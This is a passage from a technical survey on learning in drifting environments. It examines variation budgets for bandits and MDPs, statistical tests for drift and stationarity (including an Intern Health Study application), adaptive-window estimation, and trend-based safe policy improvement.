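The choice of definition also affects algorithms. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, draws a plausible set of success probabilities and takes the action that is best under them. Several versions for drifting environments draw the *current* probabilities. In this example they take the second action with probability at least $q/2$, so when $q$ is close to 1 they take it about half the time and lose about 0.15 per step. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) describes an alternative, predictive sampling, which draws future rewards instead and treats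 them as known when choosing an action. If later rewards carry no information about the next one, predictive sampling does not explore and stays with the first action.

This convincingly defines what should count as drift, but it doesn't replace the budget. The definition classifies bandits as stationary or non-stationary without measuring how far from stationary they are. The benchmark requires a probability model of how the rewards evolve, which an operator would have to justify just as they would a budget. The theory also covers only bandits, where actions don't affect future states.

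### What data can refute

Drift that lasts long enough does show up in data. Suppose an analyst has $n$ shortcut trips from before a certain date and $n$ from after it. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that both success rates lie within

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}}$$

of the average true probabilities for their periods. If the two intervals of half-width $w$ don't overlap, the probability must have moved. For a fall of $d$, the intervals are sure to separate, at this confidence level, once $w$ is at most $d/4$. This requires $n = 8\ln(80)/d^2$, or about $35/d^2$:

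| Fall in success probability | Trials needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 350,000 |

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages reduces the number of trials needed from 3,500 to about 1,200. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, a test that accounts for the small spread of outcomes needs roughly 250. But every such test needs about 100 times as much data to detect a fall one-tenth as large.

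To refute a budget, the analyst must show that the probability moved further than the budget allows. A budget of 1.0 allows a fall of 0.5. If the shortcut's probability actually fell by 0.6, the excess is 0.1, so proving the violation by this method again takes about 3,500 trials on each side. With a longer log, the analyst can divide it into blocks of equal length, compare the averages of successive blocks, and add up only the part of each difference that exceeds the margin of error. If the margin holds for all blocks at once, twice this sum is a lower bound on the total variation in L1 distance, because averaging over equal blocks never increases the total movement.

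The lower bound can be far below the true value. In the worst case for a two-route bandit with a budget of 0.6 and a million trips, the better route may change about every 17,700 trips, and its advantage is only 0.011. Detecting a shift of that size with the intervals above takes about 290,000 trials on each side of the change, so the drift that determines the regret bound is the kind we are least likely to detect from data.

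The budget is also hard to check because it counts the largest change over all state-action pairs, so a change at a single unvisited pair can exceed it unnoticed. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that a detector must visit every pair that might change, which is why DARLING inserts episodes of random actions. Even a small problem can require many visits. With 10 states, 4 actions and two possible next states per pair, a test for drops of 0.1 in a transition probability that keeps the overall error at 5% needs about 6,500 trials of each of the 40 pairs before the change and as many after it. This takes more than 500,000 steps, even if the agent could divide its time evenly among the pairs.

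Passing a test is weak support for a budget. Even if the two averages of 3,500 trips agree, the shortcut might have dropped to 0.3 for 100 trips in the middle of one period before recovering. This would shift that period's average by only 0.017 but use 2.4 of the budget. A test that scans for short outages would catch this one but miss an outage of three trips. Passing also gives no support if the test can't fail. MASTER's change detectors can't trigger at all in a run of a million steps, so the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the dynamics are stable.

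Even a perfect record of the past can't guarantee that the budget will hold, because roadworks may begin tomorrow. An operator can keep tallying the drift during deployment and switch to the safe route, or call in a person, when the lower bound on the drift exceeds the budget. This limits how long the system relies on a false assumption, but losses still occur while the evidence accumulates. Each extra look at the data also requires a stricter threshold to keep the rate of false alarms down.

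### Testing stationarity in practice

Li and colleagues developed what they believe is the first statistically sound test of stationarity for reinforcement learning from stored data. It tests whether the optimal Q-function, which gives the long-run value of each action in each state, stayed the same over a period. For each possible change date, the method does the following:

1. Estimate the optimal Q-function from the data before that date, and again from the data after it.
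2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average over the observed states and actions or as a maximum.
3. Give less weight to dates near either end of the period, where one of the estimates rests on little data.

The test statistic is the largest weighted difference over all the dates. To find out how large it could be by chance, the method uses the bootstrap, adding random noise to simulate many datasets without a change. If the test rejects stationarity for a long period but not for a shorter, more recent one, the agent can learn from the recent one alone.

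In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects, 100 time points and a change at time 50, the test kept false alarms under control at a nominal error rate of 5%. It detected changes more often with more subjects or more data from before the change, and it detected sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. In a second simulation, modeled on the study of medical interns, the test gave too many false alarms when the period began exactly at the change. The subjects' states were still adjusting to the new dynamics then, and the estimated change date tended to be about five steps late.

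The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which lasted 26 weeks. Each week, every intern had a one-in-four chance of receiving activity messages. The state included recent step counts, sleep and mood, and the reward was the average daily step count. Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to look for changes and learn a policy, and the last four to estimate how well that policy would have performed. The table compares policies learned from the data after the latest detected change with policies learned from all 22 weeks. The two numbers in the last column are for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95.

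| Specialty | Interns | Changes found | Gain from dropping older data (steps per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | At least one | 129 and 168 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | At least two | −42 and −112 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 0 |

In paediatrics, the dynamics seem to have changed and later changed back, so the older data were still useful and the policy that dropped them did worse. Such reversals also make a budget harder to check. Li and colleagues explain that when two changes within a period cancel out, the estimates before and after any given date look alike and the test statistic is small. A test over the whole period may therefore miss both changes, even though both count towards the variation budget.

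For family practice, Li and colleagues say only that the data are compatible with stationarity. The learning period had 2,750 intern-weeks, and messages were sent in only about a quarter of them. The method combines results from several random repetitions in a way that pushes insignificant p-values towards 1, so a p-value near 1 is not strong evidence that nothing changed.

The test also looks only for changes in the optimal Q-function, so it will not detect a change in the kernel that leaves those values alone. That is sensible for choosing a policy, but a variation budget limits the kernel itself. Li and colleagues leave a test of the kernel and rewards to future work. Their theory assumes that all subjects change at the same time, that the effect of past states fades, and that the best action is always better than the second best by a definite margin. The null hypothesis is that there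 was no change at all, so the test can check a budget of zero but not a budget of, say, 5.

### Learning without a limit on drift

A learner can sometimes do without a drift budget by choosing from the data how many recent observations to use. Mazzetto and Upfal estimate the latest distribution from a sequence of independent observations whose distribution drifts. They call the usual requirement of a known limit on drift "often unrealistic". Their algorithm starts with a window of one observation and compares the estimate from the last $r$ observations with the estimate from the last $2r$. It doubles the window until the two estimates differ by more than four times the allowance for sampling error, then keeps the last $r$.

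The method never estimates the drift. It only checks whether more data would make the answer noticeably different. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\min_{r}\left\{ \frac{1}{\sqrt r} + \max_{t<r}\ \lVert P_T - P_{T-t}\rVert \right\},$$

leaving out a very slowly growing term. Here $P_T$ is the latest distribution, and the distance is the largest difference in the quantities the learner wants to estimate. The algorithm thus does about as well as if someone had told it how far the older distributions were from the current one. If nothing has drifted, the window very probably grows until it covers more than half of the data.

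The second term is the largest distance from the current distribution, which can be much smaller than the total movement. In one of the paper's examples, the distribution moves by $\Delta$ at every step but keeps returning, so past distributions are never more than $\Delta$ from the current one. With $\Delta = 0.001$, a learner that chooses its window from the rate limit uses about 100 observations and has an error of order 0.1. The adaptive window keeps growing, and with enough data its error falls to order 0.001. The variation budget has the same weakness as the rate limit here, since it adds up every back-and-forth movement.

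The guarantee supports the choice of window, but it can't be used to work out how accurate the estimate is, because the drift term in the bound is unknown and the distribution may have jumped just before the final observation. A robust planner therefore can't use the bound to set the radius of an uncertainty set. The constants are also conservative, so the algorithm can be slow to discard old data. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% error rate, if the shortcut drops from 0.9 to 0.3 after a long stable period, the window still holds mostly old data until about 3,500 trips after the drop.

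The observations must also be independent, and the theory covers prediction, where data arrive whatever the learner does. An agent that has stopped using the shortcut gets no data about it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) fits an MDP more closely, since each row of a kernel is a discrete distribution. It also estimates the sampling error from the data, which gives a tighter bound when the distribution is simple, for instance when only a few of many possible next states ever occur.

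### Assuming a trend instead of a limit

Chandak and colleagues replace the limit on drift with an assumption about its shape. They want to update a policy without making it worse than an existing safe policy, such as a doctor's initial treatment plan. They explain that some assumption is unavoidable because, if the environment can change arbitrarily, past data place no limits on how any policy could perform in a future episode.

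Chandak and colleagues show that a rate limit on the kernel and rewards, the natural choice, gives very weak guarantees. Their bound on the change in a policy's discounted return contains the same factor of $\gamma\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ as Csáji and Monostori's bound on optimal values, plus a term for drift in the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and kernel rows that move by 0.001 in L1 distance per episode, the kernel's drift alone adds 9.9 to the bound every episode. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes the bound allows any possible change. Chandak and colleagues also give an example in which the bound holds with equality, so its weakness is not due to a loose proof.

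They therefore make an assumption about performance directly. The expected return of each policy must follow a smooth trend over the episodes, built from a fixed set of known curves such as sine waves, plus independent noise. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Split the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. For any policy of interest, estimate how it would have performed in each past episode. The method does this by giving more weight to episodes in which the agent happened to act as that policy would have, a technique called importance sampling.
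3. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it to the future episode, with a confidence interval.
4. On the training set, search for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower limit.
5. On the test set, compare that policy with the safe one. Switch only if the lower limit of the new policy's forecast is above the upper limit of the safe policy's forecast.

The split is necessary because the highest-scoring of many candidates probably got its score partly by luck. If the two limits in step 5 each have an error rate of $\alpha/2$, the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most about $\alpha$. When the data are inconclusive, the safe policy stays in place.

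A trend is a stronger assumption than a budget. In the delivery example, suppose the shortcut's probability starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.0001 per trip, reaching 0.7 after 2,000 trips. A straight line fitted to those trips forecasts 0.6 at trip 3,000, give or take about 0.06, so the agent knows roughly when to change routes. A budget gives no such forecast because it allows the probability to rise as easily as fall. But if the city repairs the road at trip 2,000, the fitted line still forecasts a decline, and its confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility of a repair.

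Users can partly check the trend assumption by using standard tests of how well a curve fits past data, but, as with a budget, a good past fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that performance must not jump, that past actions must not influence the drift, and that importance sampling can make the estimates very noisy. Because the set of curves is fixed while the number of episodes grows, the trend must also have some lasting overall pattern, such as a repeating cycle. The guarantee is relative to the safe policy, so if that policy deteriorates, the method is only guaranteed not to choose something worse.

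### Budgets as conditions

The best defence of a variation budget is that it is a condition in a theorem, not a forecast. A regret theorem has the form "if the total variation is at most $B$, the regret is at most a given amount", which is true whether or not anyone can verify the condition. Chandak and colleagues show that some condition is needed, and this one is fairly mild because it doesn't require the drift to be smooth, follow a trend or happen at known times. It also lets researchers compare algorithms on equal terms, which is mostly what they use it for.

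The usual alternative is to assume a fixed environment. This is a much stronger assumption because it amounts to a drift budget of zero, which is harder to justify than a budget of, say, 5. Aigner and colleagues, for example, use past data to build uncertainty sets that shrink towards the true distribution, but only because they assume that every observation comes from that same distribution.

These theorems can also be useful when hidden variation is large, as long as some correct description of the environment has a small total variation. A regret bound holds for every correct description, provided regret and variation use the same one. The coin-flip shortcut has a variation of 200,000 under one description and zero under the other, and the operator can use the second. Regret is then measured against a benchmark of 0.9 per trip, which is the most that any agent without knowledge of the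 coin could earn.

This defence works better for learning than for robust planning, because a budget that is too low raises a learner's regret bound only gradually but makes a planner's guarantee false. Suppose a planner uses a budget of 0.6 to guarantee a success rate of at least 0.6, and takes the shortcut for the whole run without checking again. If the shortcut's success rate drops to 0.3 on the first day, the true variation is twice the budget, and the success rate is half the guaranteed minimum on every trip from then on.
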